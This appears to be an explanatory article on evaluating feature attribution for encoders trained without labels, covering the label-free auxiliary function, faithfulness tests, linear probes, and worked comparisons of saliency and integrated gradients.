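# Evaluating feature attribution for representations learned without labels

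## What it means to explain a representation without labels

Feature attribution methods explain a trained model's output for a particular input by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a moment in a recording, influenced that output. Researchers built nearly all of these methods for models that predict something with a name, such as the class of an image or the risk of a disease. But many networks learn from unlabeled data to turn an input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other programs then search, cluster or classify. Since about 2021, researchers have adapted attribution to these networks, and they have had to work out how to tell a good attribution from a bad one when nobody knows what the numbers in the representation stand for.

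MNIST is a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. A classifier turns an image's 784 pixels into ten probabilities, one per digit. To explain why the classifier labelled an image a 7, someone can pick the probability for 7 and look for the pixels that raised it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, trained such a classifier, along with a network that compresses the image into four numbers and redraws the digit from them. The classifier also compresses the image into four numbers, but has one more layer that turns them into ten probabilities. Without that layer, the output for a 7 might be, for example, (1.3, −0.2, 4.1, 0.6). None of these numbers is the score for 7, so there is no equivalent of the probability for 7 to pick and trace back to the pixels.

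Explaining a single coordinate, such as the largest, does not help much. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that swapping two axes, or rotating or mirroring the whole space, leaves every distance and angle between the codes unchanged, so what the third coordinate represents is an accident of training. Averaging over the coordinates has a similar problem. In *RELAX*, a paper on a method that hides parts of an image and measures how the code changes, Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2023) built a comparison method that explains every coordinate separately and takes the mean. They warn that this adds a lot of noise, because many coordinates carry no relevant information about the input. The mean also depends on the axes, since flipping the sign of one coordinate changes the average explanation without changing the distances between codes.

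The encoder is the trained network f, and the representation of an input x is the vector f(x) that it produces. Representations lie in the latent space, which has one axis for each number in the vector. The digit example has four axes, but there are often hundreds. A feature is one part of the input, here usually a pixel or a time step. An attribution score is the number that a method assigns to one feature, and all the scores for one input make up its attribution map, which people often draw as a heat map over the picture.

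Several methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of a feature. Crabbé and van der Schaar use a black image for MNIST digits, the average normal heartbeat for heart recordings, and a blurred copy of the original image for colour photographs. No baseline is neutral in every setting. Black means "no ink" in MNIST, but in a photograph it may be part of the object, such as a cat's black fur.

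An explanation is "label-free" if we choose what to explain without using class labels, even if the encoder learned from labels. Crabbé and van der Schaar also apply their method to the inner layer of the digit classifier, treating its four numbers exactly like those of the other network.

Explaining a representation matters in practice because some systems use the vector directly. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) describes a system that finds CT images of livers similar to a given one by comparing representations. A doctor who wants to know which parts of an image affected the result has no class score to explain. Explanations can also help researchers compare encoders. Researchers usually rate encoders by the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on top of each, but as Wickstrøm and colleagues observe, two encoders can reach similar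 accuracy from different features.

### How an encoder learns without labels

Training without labels requires a pretext task, meaning one whose answer is already in the data. Experiments on label-free attribution often use four kinds of encoder, which differ mainly in their pretext task.

A denoising autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder, a second network trained to rebuild the input from the representation. Crabbé and van der Schaar add random noise to each digit and train the pair to return the clean image. The representation has only four numbers, so the encoder has to use them for whatever helps most in redrawing the digit. After training, the decoder is discarded. One variant of this network rebuilds images that have no added noise, and another fills in pixels, about one in five, that were blanked out at random.

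For sequences, the usual choice is a recurrent autoencoder, often with long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which read the input one step at a time and carry a running state along. Crabbé and van der Schaar use one that reads a single heartbeat of 140 time steps, and they take its 64-number state at the last step as the representation. They trained it to reconstruct 2,919 normal heartbeats and kept the abnormal ones for the attribution experiment. The explanations therefore concern a kind of input the encoder was not trained on, which is relevant when comparing the heartbeat results with those on images.

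SimCLR is a contrastive encoder with no decoder. Training takes two randomly altered copies of one picture, such as two different crops, and pulls their representations together while pushing those of other pictures away. A small extra network sits on top of the encoder during training and is removed afterwards. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's set-up, the remaining encoder turns each small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset into 512 numbers.

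A variational autoencoder (VAE) produces a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and the decoder works from a random draw around that mean. A training penalty keeps these distributions close to a standard bell curve. "Disentangled" variants strengthen or reshape the penalty in the hope that each coordinate will follow one cause of variation in the data, such as a shape's position or size. The VAE is a difficult but useful case because, if its coordinates did have separate meanings, an explanation of the whole vector might blur them together.

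### Faithfulness, plausibility and encoder quality

Any attribution method will return a map for any encoder, and a bad map can still look plausible. For example, a method that simply highlighted the bright pixels of an MNIST image would neatly trace the strokes of a 7. Most people would find this map convincing, even though the method never used the encoder.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process behind the model's output; for an encoder, this means how well the ranking of features reflects what the representation depends on. They argue that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could judge would already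 understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human-made answer keys have the same problem, since they encode what the model *should* have used.

Helping users also doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting the model's errors, but the highlights would not explain what the model did.

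Some of the label-free literature draws this distinction less sharply. Wickstrøm and colleagues call explanations that people understand and that fit human intuition the ultimate goal of the field, and they describe their numerical scores as stand-ins for human evaluation. One group of scores measures whether the highlighted pixels fall on objects that human annotators have outlined. They also ran a study in which 13 people chose the explanation they preferred. Agreement with human judgment is a reasonable goal for a tool that doctors or engineers will read, but it is weak evidence about the encoder. It is even weaker than in the labelled case, because there is no label to specify which object the encoder should represent.

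An attribution map can be faithful to an encoder without matching what a viewer expects. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), a paper on encoders with sparse representations, includes a picture of a tabby cat with a laptop in the background. For one version of the encoder, the map puts much of its weight on the background. When the researchers used that encoder to search for similar images, it tended to return laptops, which fits the map fairly well, although a viewer who expects the cat will think the map has failed. When they cropped out the laptop, the map and the search results both shifted to the cat. One picture proves little about the method in general, but agreement with the search results is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with the viewer.

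Nobody knows the true ranking of features for a trained network, so there is nothing to compare each map with directly. In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) got around this by writing a simple similarity function by hand, so that they knew which inputs mattered, and then training a neural network to reproduce it on every possible input. The argument is that since the network and the function give identical outputs, their explanations should be identical too. This is an assumption, and Jacovi and Goldberg list it among those behind most tests of faithfulness. It seems fairly safe when the explanation concerns only how outputs depend on inputs. The more serious limitation is that the method needs a function simple enough to write down, and nobody can write one for the encoders people want to explain.

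The remaining option is to test attributions indirectly. A heat map implies that some features matter more than others, so one can erase the supposedly important ones and see whether the output changes. The masking test for encoders does this by measuring how far the representation moves. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests also assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. This assumption could fail if, for example, either of two neighbouring pixels is enough for the encoder to detect a stroke. Erasing only one of them would then have no effect, so a test on single pixels would rate both as irrelevant.

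The result of a test also depends on which network's output it measures. Wickstrøm and colleagues compute the score they call faithfulness from the class probabilities of AlexNet, an older image classifier, while the maps explain the representations of other networks. A high score means that the highlighted pixels matter to AlexNet. They may also matter to the encoder, but showing that requires separate evidence.

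There is still no agreed standard for testing faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about language models, treats it as an open validation problem, in which different indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg advised against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, because every explanation simplifies and a counterexample will always turn up. They preferred to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. For encoders, this means that a result for digits may not carry over to heartbeats.

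The quality of an attribution map is easy to confuse with the quality of the encoder it explains, but the two are separate. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied encoders that are right for the wrong reasons. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner. They took PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images, and trained a classifier on its representations to separate COVID-19 from other chest X-rays. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6%, but it fell to 75.2% on the subset of images from more varied sources, where 40% of the negative cases were classified as positive. Using attribution, the researchers traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 images to text printed on both scans.

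That map was probably right and the encoder at fault, though a radiologist might well call the map a bad explanation because it ignores the lungs. Kauffmann and colleagues have firmer evidence of the same problem in CLIP, a general encoder trained on images with their captions. Its maps for pictures of garbage trucks highlighted a logo in the corner. When the researchers pasted a logo onto every truck image, so that it no longer distinguished one kind of truck from another, accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 80.5%. The encoder did depend on the logo, though a drop of 4.5 points suggests that it also used many other features. A faithful map of a poor encoder will look wrong to an expert, and a method that smoothed the flaw away would please the expert but hide the encoder's fault.

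### From class scores to whole representations

Feature attribution was first developed for classifiers, and the first methods that went beyond classifiers still explained a single number. In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) noted that explanation research had dealt overwhelmingly with supervised learning, and set out to explain why a clustering algorithm assigns a data point to a particular cluster. They rewrote the algorithm as a neural network that outputs a membership score, which is roughly how much further the point is from the nearest other cluster than from its own. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique made for classifiers, to trace that score back to the input features.

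A year later, Eberle and colleagues introduced BiLRP, a comparable method for explaining similarity. It takes the inner product of two representations and divides it among pairs of features, one from each input. The X-ray finding came from this method, and researchers have since applied it to text encoders, according to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025). But neither approach explains the representation of one image on its own, because a cluster score requires clusters and a similarity requires a second input.

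Two general proposals followed within months of each other. In a December 2021 preprint, Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues presented RELAX as the first attribution approach for representations. Given the earlier work on clustering and similarity, that claim holds only for explaining a single input's whole vector, which is presumably what they meant. In 2022, Crabbé and van der Schaar wrapped the encoder in an auxiliary function with a single output so that existing attribution methods could run unchanged. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022), which soon proposed a rival method, cites these two as the approaches that explain the representation as a whole.

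Researchers have not agreed on which single number to explain. *HiLRP* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between the representations of an image and its mirror image, so its map marks the evidence for what stays the same when the image is flipped. The cat-and-laptop maps in *Rectified LpJEPA* explain the squared length of the representation vector, so they mark whatever makes it long. Two such maps of the same image can differ even if both are faithful, because they explain different quantities.

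## Turning a representation into a single number that can be attributed

A gradient is a list of how fast one output number changes as each input feature changes. An encoder with 512 outputs has 512 such lists. Saliency, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP all use gradients, so someone has to choose which single number to explain before any of them can score an image's pixels.

With a labelled model, the meaning of the outputs guides the choice of which number to explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a network that predicts a prostate cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. A doctor can ask for an explanation of either risk, or of the difference between them to see what drives the effect of treatment. For image classifiers, people usually explain the output for the true class, or for the predicted class if they don't know the true one.

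### Weighting classes by their probability

Crabbé and van der Schaar begin with a less common option, which is to explain all the classes at once and weight each by its probability. Let a_i(f_j, x) be the score that an attribution method gives feature i for its influence on output j. The combined score is then

b_i(f, x) = Σ_j f_j(x) · a_i(f_j, x).

If a digit classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9 of being a 7 and 0.1 of being a 1, the combined map is nine tenths of the map for 7 plus one tenth of the map for 1. As the probability of one class approaches 1, the combined map approaches the usual map for that class alone. Crabbé and van der Schaar knew of no earlier work that used this weighting. They suspected this was because it takes too much computation, since a model with a thousand classes would need a thousand maps for every image.

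Linearity removes that cost. An attribution method is linear if its explanation of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of its explanations of each function. Slopes behave this way: the slope of 0.9u + 0.1v is 0.9 times the slope of u plus 0.1 times the slope of v. The weights f_j(x) are constants, because they come from the original image, so they can move inside the method:

Σ_j f_j(x) · a_i(f_j, x) = a_i(Σ_j f_j(x) · f_j, x).

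The right-hand side needs only one call to the attribution method, on the function g_x(x̃) = Σ_j f_j(x) · f_j(x̃). Here x̃ is any input at which the method evaluates the function, such as a darkened copy of x. In the digit example, g_x(x̃) is 0.9 times the probability that x̃ is a 7 plus 0.1 times the probability that it is a 1.

This shortcut fails for maps that show the absolute value of each slope, as many saliency maps do. Suppose a pixel has a weighted slope of +2 for one class and −2 for another. Adding the absolute values from the two maps gives 4, but a single call gives 0 because it adds the slopes before taking the absolute value. Crabbé and van der Schaar's formulas use signed slopes, so the two calculations agree.

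They suggest that the weighting may be most useful when the probabilities are fairly even, since a map for one class would ignore the others. But it can also fail in that case. If a classifier with two classes gives each a probability of 0.5, g_x is half the sum of the two probabilities, which is 0.5 for every input. Because g_x is constant, every pixel scores zero, including those that would change the classifier's decision.

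### The auxiliary function

For an encoder, Crabbé and van der Schaar keep the same formula and put the coordinates of the representation in place of the class probabilities. The sum becomes an inner product:

g_x(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩ = Σ_j f_j(x) · f_j(x̃).

They call g_x the auxiliary function, and define the label-free score of feature i as b_i(f, x) = a_i(g_x, x).

In the earlier example, the image of a 7 has the representation (1.3, −0.2, 4.1, 0.6). At the original image, g_x equals 1.3² + 0.2² + 4.1² + 0.6² = 18.9, of which the third coordinate contributes 16.8. Pixels that strongly affect the third coordinate will therefore tend to dominate the map, while the second coordinate will hardly affect it.

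The algorithm is a thin wrapper around the encoder:

1. Run the encoder on x and store f(x) as a constant vector.
2. Define a function that takes any input x̃, runs the encoder on it, and returns the inner product of the result with the stored vector.
3. Give this function to an existing attribution method, together with x and, if the method needs one, a baseline.
4. Take the method's output as the label-free scores, one per feature.

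*Welcome to lfxai’s documentation!*, Crabbé's guide to the accompanying software, gives an MNIST example. A single call takes the encoder, the test images, integrated gradients as the method and a black image as the baseline. The software handles images in batches and pairs each one with its own stored vector.

If f(x) varied along with x̃ instead of staying constant, the function would become ⟨f(x̃), f(x̃)⟩, the squared length of the representation, which the cat-and-laptop maps in *Rectified LpJEPA* explain. At the original image, the slopes of the squared length are twice those of g_x, so saliency would rank the pixels the same either way. Integrated gradients also uses slopes at points between the baseline and the image, where one function's slopes are not simply twice the other's, so its ranking could change.

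One backward pass through the network gives the slopes of a single output with respect to every input feature. Explaining each of the CIFAR-10 encoder's 512 coordinates separately would therefore take 512 passes, or 25,600 for a method that averages slopes over 50 points. With the auxiliary function, the same method needs only 50. A longer representation adds terms to the inner product, but they require negligible computation compared with running the encoder.

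### Completeness and invariance

Some attribution methods are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the explained output minus a constant, a_0. For integrated gradients, a_0 is the output at the baseline; for SHAP, it is the average output over the data. Crabbé and van der Schaar show that the label-free scores inherit this property. If the underlying method is linear and complete, then

Σ_i b_i(f, x) = Σ_i a_i(g_x, x) = g_x(x) − a_0 = ‖f(x)‖² − a_0.

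The first step is the definition of the label-free score, the second applies completeness to g_x, and the third holds because the inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length.

For integrated gradients, the constant is ⟨f(x), f(x̄)⟩. If the encoder turned a black image into (0.5, 0.1, 1.0, −0.3), the constant would be 4.55 for the example above, and the scores of the 784 pixels would add up to 18.9 − 4.55 = 14.35. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that the corresponding result for BiLRP, the method for explaining similarity, holds only for networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer.

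Completeness gives the scores a meaningful total but doesn't determine how to divide it among the pixels. Giving every pixel an equal share of the 14.35 would satisfy completeness but would be useless as a ranking. The result also doesn't cover saliency, which is linear but not complete.

The second property deals with the arbitrary axes of the latent space. An orthogonal transformation T is a rotation, a reflection, a swap of axes or any combination of these, and it leaves every inner product unchanged: ⟨Tu, Tv⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩. If we apply T to everything the encoder produces, the new auxiliary function is

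⟨T f(x), T f(x̃)⟩ = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩ = g_x(x̃).

This is the same function as before, so the attribution scores are the same. The proof assumes that the method's scores depend only on the function, not on how a network computes it. That is true of gradients, but Crabbé and van der Schaar note that it is not true of LRP, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to LRP.

A two-coordinate example shows why the invariance matters. Suppose an encoder maps an image to (3, 4), and maps the same image with one stroke erased to (1, 2). Erasing the stroke lowers g_x from 25 to 11. If we rotate the latent space by a quarter turn, so that each point (u, v) moves to (−v, u), the two representations become (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), and g_x still falls from 25 to 11. By contrast, erasing the stroke lowers the first coordinate by 2 before the rotation but raises it by 2 afterwards. It lowers the average of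 the two coordinates from 3.5 to 1.5 before the rotation but leaves it at −0.5 afterwards, so the stroke would appear to have no effect.

However, stretching an axis does change the scores. An autoencoder could multiply its first coordinate by ten and have the decoder divide it by ten, and it would reconstruct every digit exactly as before. The representations in the example would become (30, 4) and (10, 2), and g_x would fall from 916 to 308, with almost all of the drop due to the first coordinate. The proof does not cover stretching, because stretching changes distances, but the resulting encoder is no better or worse at its pretext task. Moving the origin of the latent space also changes the scores, even though it changes no distances.

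### Is it reasonable to weight by activation?

In a classifier, it makes sense for a class with a probability near zero to have little influence on the map. The coordinates of a representation are not probabilities, so the weighting needs another justification. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that it makes sense "in most cases" because the coordinates are typically the outputs of activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or the sigmoid, which squeezes values into the range from 0 to 1. An inactive unit then outputs a value close to zero, so it contributes little to the score, and more active units contribute more.

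The argument fits some of their encoders better than others. The CIFAR-10 encoder is a ResNet-18, which normally ends with a ReLU followed by averaging, so its coordinates are never negative. But the last layer of the MNIST encoder has no activation function, so its four numbers can be positive or negative. The heartbeat encoder's LSTM state can also be negative, since its values normally lie between −1 and 1.

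Negative coordinates can be credited correctly. If a coordinate is −3 and a pixel pushes it to −4, its contribution to g_x rises from 9 to 12, so the pixel gets credit for strengthening it. Coordinates at zero are a problem because they get no weight, even when the zero is informative. A ReLU unit at zero has usually failed to find the pattern it responds to, but a coordinate that runs from −5 to 5 may carry just as much information at zero as anywhere else. For example, one coordinate might track a digit's slant, with −5 for a strong left lean, 5 for a strong right lean, and 0 for upright. For an upright 7, the pixels that make the digit upright get no credit through this coordinate, even though the decoder needs that zero to redraw the digit correctly.

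Invariance to rotation also weakens the argument about active units. A rotation can mix active and inactive units until no coordinate is near zero without changing the scores, so the scores can't depend on which individual units are active. A geometric interpretation explains the scores better, in which g_x is how far the representation of x̃ extends in the direction of f(x), multiplied by the length of f(x).

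On this reading, g_x also misses any change in the representation at right angles to f(x). If f(x) is (3, 4) and masking some pixels moves the representation to (−1, 7), then g_x stays at 25, because −3 + 28 = 25. Yet the representation has moved a distance of 5, as far as if it had moved to the origin. The undecided classifier has the same problem because its two probabilities can only change by equal and opposite amounts, which is at right angles to (0.5, 0.5). So a feature can matter a great deal to the representation and still get a low score if its effect is mostly at right angles to f(x).

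Other methods use cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, or compare the input with a chosen set of examples. They therefore rest on different assumptions about which changes in the representation matter.

### Explaining a single latent unit or a probe

The simplest alternative is to explain one coordinate and ignore the rest. This could be better than using the auxiliary function if each coordinate had its own meaning, as the designers of disentangled VAEs intend. Crabbé and van der Schaar found the maps of single coordinates hard to interpret even in these models, as did Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*. However, Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”*, got more distinct maps by adding a smoothness penalty during training.

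Researchers with some labelled data can instead use a linear probe. They freeze the encoder's weights and train a single linear layer to predict classes from its representations. They then explain the probe's raw score, or logit, for a class c, which is ⟨w_c, f(x̃)⟩ + b_c, where w_c is a vector of learned weights and b_c is a constant. The auxiliary function also takes the inner product of the representation with a fixed vector, but that vector is f(x) rather than one learned from labels.

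A probe's attribution map shows which pixels support a named class, such as "garbage truck". But producing the map requires labels, and it leaves out anything in the representation that the probe does not use for that class. The map also depends heavily on how the probe was trained.

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, tested this on five kinds of frozen encoder, mostly using ResNet-50, a standard image network. One was trained on class labels. The others were MoCo v2, a contrastive encoder like SimCLR; BYOL and DINO, which learn by matching the outputs of a slowly updated copy of themselves; and CLIP. For each encoder, they trained one probe with cross-entropy and another with binary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, requires the class probabilities to sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no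 question.

To compare the maps, they arranged images of different classes in a grid and asked for an explanation of one class. Their score is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the image of that class. With LRP as the attribution method, the scores were:

| Encoder | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised | 9% | 32% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
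| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

The probes' accuracy hardly changed, going from 71.2% to 70.6% for DINO and from 75.5% to 75.6% for the supervised encoder. Grid scores also improved with integrated gradients, not just LRP, rising from 14% to 28% for the supervised encoder. Gairola and colleagues also found gains for vision transformers, a different type of image network, though some were much smaller. With one attribution method designed for transformers, DINO's score rose from 31% to 43%.

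They suspect the cause is that cross-entropy doesn't fully determine the probe's weights. Adding the same vector Δw to the weights of every class shifts all the logits for an image by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training doesn't favor one version of the weights over another. In one example, they built two probes with identical predictions and explained the class "bighorn" with both. One map scored 65.7% on the grid and the other 11.9%. Binary cross-entropy rules out such shifts, because raising every logit would make the probe wrongly predict that other classes are present.

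The probes that Gairola and colleagues call functionally equivalent produce the same probabilities but different logits. The maps explain the logits, so both maps could be faithful. For a linear attribution method, the extra vector adds the same unwanted map to every class's explanation. Explaining the difference between two classes' logits would cancel that map, much as the doctor in the prostate example subtracts one risk from another.

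On ordinary networks trained without class labels, binary cross-entropy did not consistently improve the grid scores of Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its slope, or of GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. The researchers also removed the least important pixels first and checked how stable the prediction remained. On ordinary networks, LRP consistently did better in this test with binary cross-entropy, while the other methods gave mixed results. Removing pixels is a more direct test of faithfulness than the grid score, which is higher when a map highlights where a person would expect the evidence to be.

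More complex probes changed the maps again. Gairola and colleagues replaced the linear layer on DINO with three "B-cos" layers, which are easier to explain because their design encourages the weights to line up with the inputs. The grid score for integrated gradients rose from 70% to 89%, and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Ordinary three-layer probes also improved accuracy, but they often lowered the grid score on the same dataset.

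The paper concludes that how the probe is trained affects explanations much more than how the encoder is trained. The LRP scores don't clearly support this. Changing the probe's loss raised the scores by 18 to 40 points, but the gap between CLIP and DINO was 33 points with cross-entropy and 41 with binary cross-entropy, so both choices seem to matter about equally here.

A linear probe's map is evidence about the encoder and the probe together, although Gairola and colleagues also argue that it directly reflects the encoder because the probe only combines the encoder's outputs. For a linear attribution method, the map is a weighted sum of the maps of the individual coordinates. The weights come from the probe, and the same frozen DINO encoder scored 52% with one set and 92% with another. The auxiliary function avoids this problem because its weights are the representation itself, so it needs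 no second model. Its scores still depend on the scale and origin that the encoder's training happened to give the latent space.

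## How saliency, integrated gradients and SHAP rank input features

The auxiliary function g_x gives each input a single number to explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar scored each input feature's influence on that number with four existing methods: saliency, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT. These methods can rank the same features differently, even when each works as designed.

A made-up encoder with three input features shows how this happens. Let

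f(x) = (min(x₁, 2), x₂, 2x₃),

and suppose that the input is x = (3, 1, 0.5) and the baseline is zero for every feature. The first coordinate follows x₁ up to 2 and then stays there, however large x₁ becomes. The other two coordinates have no such limit. The representation is f(x) = (2, 1, 1), so the auxiliary function is

g_x(x̃) = 2·min(x̃₁, 2) + x̃₂ + 2x̃₃.

At the input itself, g_x equals 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

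### Saliency

Saliency is the slope of g_x at the input:

b_i(f, x) = ∂g_x/∂x̃_i, evaluated at x̃ = x.

Once f(x) is stored, computing the saliency scores takes one more run of the encoder and one backward pass. A score of 2 means that a tiny increase in the feature raises g_x by about twice that amount.

In the example, x₁ is already above 2, where g_x has saturated. Small changes to x₁ no longer affect g_x, but dropping x₁ to zero would reduce it a lot. The saliency scores are (0, 1, 2), so x₁ ranks last even though it contributes four of the six units of g_x. Real encoders can saturate too. For example, the LSTM layers in the heartbeat encoder pass their values through functions that flatten out at both ends.

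Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe the same problem with a single feature. Their function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so saliency gives the feature a score of zero, even though the output is higher than at x = 0. This violates an axiom they call sensitivity, which they argue an attribution method should satisfy. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the two outputs differ, that feature should get a non-zero score.

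### Saliency only measures the length of the representation

Label-free saliency has another limitation, which Crabbé and van der Schaar do not discuss but which follows from their formula. It comes from the link, noted earlier, between the slopes of g_x and those of the squared length. Because f(x) is a constant in g_x, the slope at the input is

∂g_x/∂x̃_i (x) = Σ_j f_j(x) · ∂f_j/∂x_i (x).

Now take half the squared length of the representation and differentiate it with the chain rule:

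∂/∂x_i ½‖f(x)‖² = ∂/∂x_i ½ Σ_j f_j(x)² = Σ_j f_j(x) · ∂f_j/∂x_i (x).

The two results are identical, so label-free saliency is the gradient of ½‖f(x)‖². It measures how each feature changes the length of the representation and ignores changes in direction. In the example, ½‖f(x)‖² is ½(min(x₁, 2)² + x₂² + 4x₃²), and its gradient at the input is again (0, 1, 2).

If an encoder scales every representation to length one, ½‖f(x)‖² is ½ for every input, so all its slopes are zero. Every feature then gets a saliency score of zero, no matter how strongly it affects the representation. Suppose an encoder turns a single number t into the point (cos t, sin t) on a circle of radius one. Changing t by 0.1 always moves the representation by about 0.1, but g_x(t̃) = cos(t̃ − t) peaks at t̃ = t, so its slope there is zero. A method that compares the input with a baseline avoids this problem. With a baseline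 of zero, integrated gradients gives t a score of 1 − cos t.

This matters in practice for contrastive encoders. SimCLR's training loss compares only the directions of vectors, and code for such encoders often scales the output to length one. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid exact zeros because they explain the output of the ResNet-18 itself, where they list no normalisation step. If someone applied saliency to a normalised output, the scores would be zero apart from rounding errors. The software would still rank the features and draw a map, but the ranking would be meaningless.

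Removing the normalisation makes the scores non-zero, but they still measure only effects on the vector's length. An image search that uses cosine similarity ignores length, so saliency would rank the pixels by their effect on something the search doesn't use. Transformers have a similar problem if they end with layer normalisation, which gives every vector almost the same length before a learned rescaling.

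### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. Instead of using only the slope at the input, it averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

b_i(f, x) = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂g_x/∂x̃_i (x̄ + τ(x − x̄)) dτ.

At τ = 0 the method looks at the baseline, and at τ = 1 it looks at the input. For an MNIST digit with a black baseline, the points in between are dimmed copies of the digit. In practice, the computation has four steps:

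1. Set up g_x and choose a baseline.
2. Create a series of inputs at regular intervals between the baseline and x.
3. Compute the slopes of g_x at each of these inputs and average them for each feature.
4. Multiply each feature's average slope by x_i − x̄_i.

A high score means that moving the feature from its baseline value to its actual value accounts for much of the rise in g_x along this line.

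In the example, the line consists of the points (3τ, τ, 0.5τ). x₁ reaches 2 at τ = 2/3, so its slope is 2 over the first two thirds of the line and 0 over the rest, which averages 4/3. Multiplying this average by x₁'s value of 3 gives a score of 4. The other slopes are constant, so x₂ scores 1 × 1 = 1 and x₃ scores 0.5 × 2 = 1. The scores (4, 1, 1) add up to 6, which is ‖f(x)‖², as completeness requires when the baseline's representation is zero. Integrated gradients ranks x₁ first, while saliency ranked it last, and resetting x₁ to its baseline does move the representation further than resetting either of the other features.

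In their list of formulas, Crabbé and van der Schaar write the line as x + τ(x − x̄), which starts at the input and moves away from the baseline. The definition by Sundararajan and colleagues starts at the baseline. With the printed formula, a white pixel with a black baseline would become twice as bright as white. In the example, the формula gives (0, 1, 1), which adds up to 2 instead of 6, so it isn't complete. The formula for Gradient SHAP has the same error, but it probably did not affect the experiments. Crabbé and van der Schaar ran all four methods with Captum, an open-source attribution library whose Gradient SHAP code picks points between the baseline and the input.

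Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms because they found no test that could show whether a bad result came from unnatural altered images, a faulty model or a faulty attribution method. Besides sensitivity, they required implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values.

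*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to some of these uniqueness claims. It gives four new sets of axioms, each of which picks out integrated gradients from a class of attribution methods. It also shows that sharp corners in a network's function, such as those from ReLU and max, are not a problem for the method, because the scores match those for smooth approximations of the network. The function min(x₁, 2) has such a corner.

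These results concern how to divide g_x among the features, so they can't correct for anything g_x leaves out, such as a change in the representation orthogonal to f(x).

### Multiplying by the distance from the baseline

The values change from (0, 1, 2) to (4, 1, 1) because integrated gradients averages the slopes and multiplies them by x_i − x̄_i. The table shows the effect of each step.

| | Slope at the input | Slope averaged along the line |
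|---|---:|---:|
| Not multiplied | (0, 1, 2) | (1.33, 1, 2) |
| Multiplied by x_i − x̄_i | (0, 1, 1) | (4, 1, 1) |

Averaging the gradients corrects for saturation and raises x₁'s score from 0 to 1.33, but x₃ still ranks higher. Multiplying each average by the input's difference from its baseline then puts x₁ first, because x₁ differs by 3 and x₃ by only 0.5. This step also removes x₃'s lead over x₂.

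One argument for multiplying is that it makes the scores independent of the features' units. If we recorded x₃ in millimetres instead of centimetres, its slope would be ten times smaller and its distance from the baseline ten times larger, so its integrated gradients score would stay the same, while its saliency score would fall to a tenth. Independence from units matters for medical records that mix ages, weights and blood pressures, but less for pixels, which all use the same scale.

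Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a feature at its baseline value always scores zero, even if it matters to the encoder. On MNIST with a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero. The empty space beside a 1 may matter to the encoder, since a stroke there could turn the digit into a 7. Saliency can give those pixels a high score, but integrated gradients cannot. In a heartbeat recording with the average normal heartbeat as the baseline, any time step that matches the average scores zero. In a colour photograph with a blurred baseline, the difference is small in smooth areas such as a clear sky and large around sharp edges, so the map may look like an outline of the objects partly because of the multiplication. The multiplication also helps a ranking beat randomly chosen features in the masking test, since masking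 a feature that is already at its baseline changes nothing.

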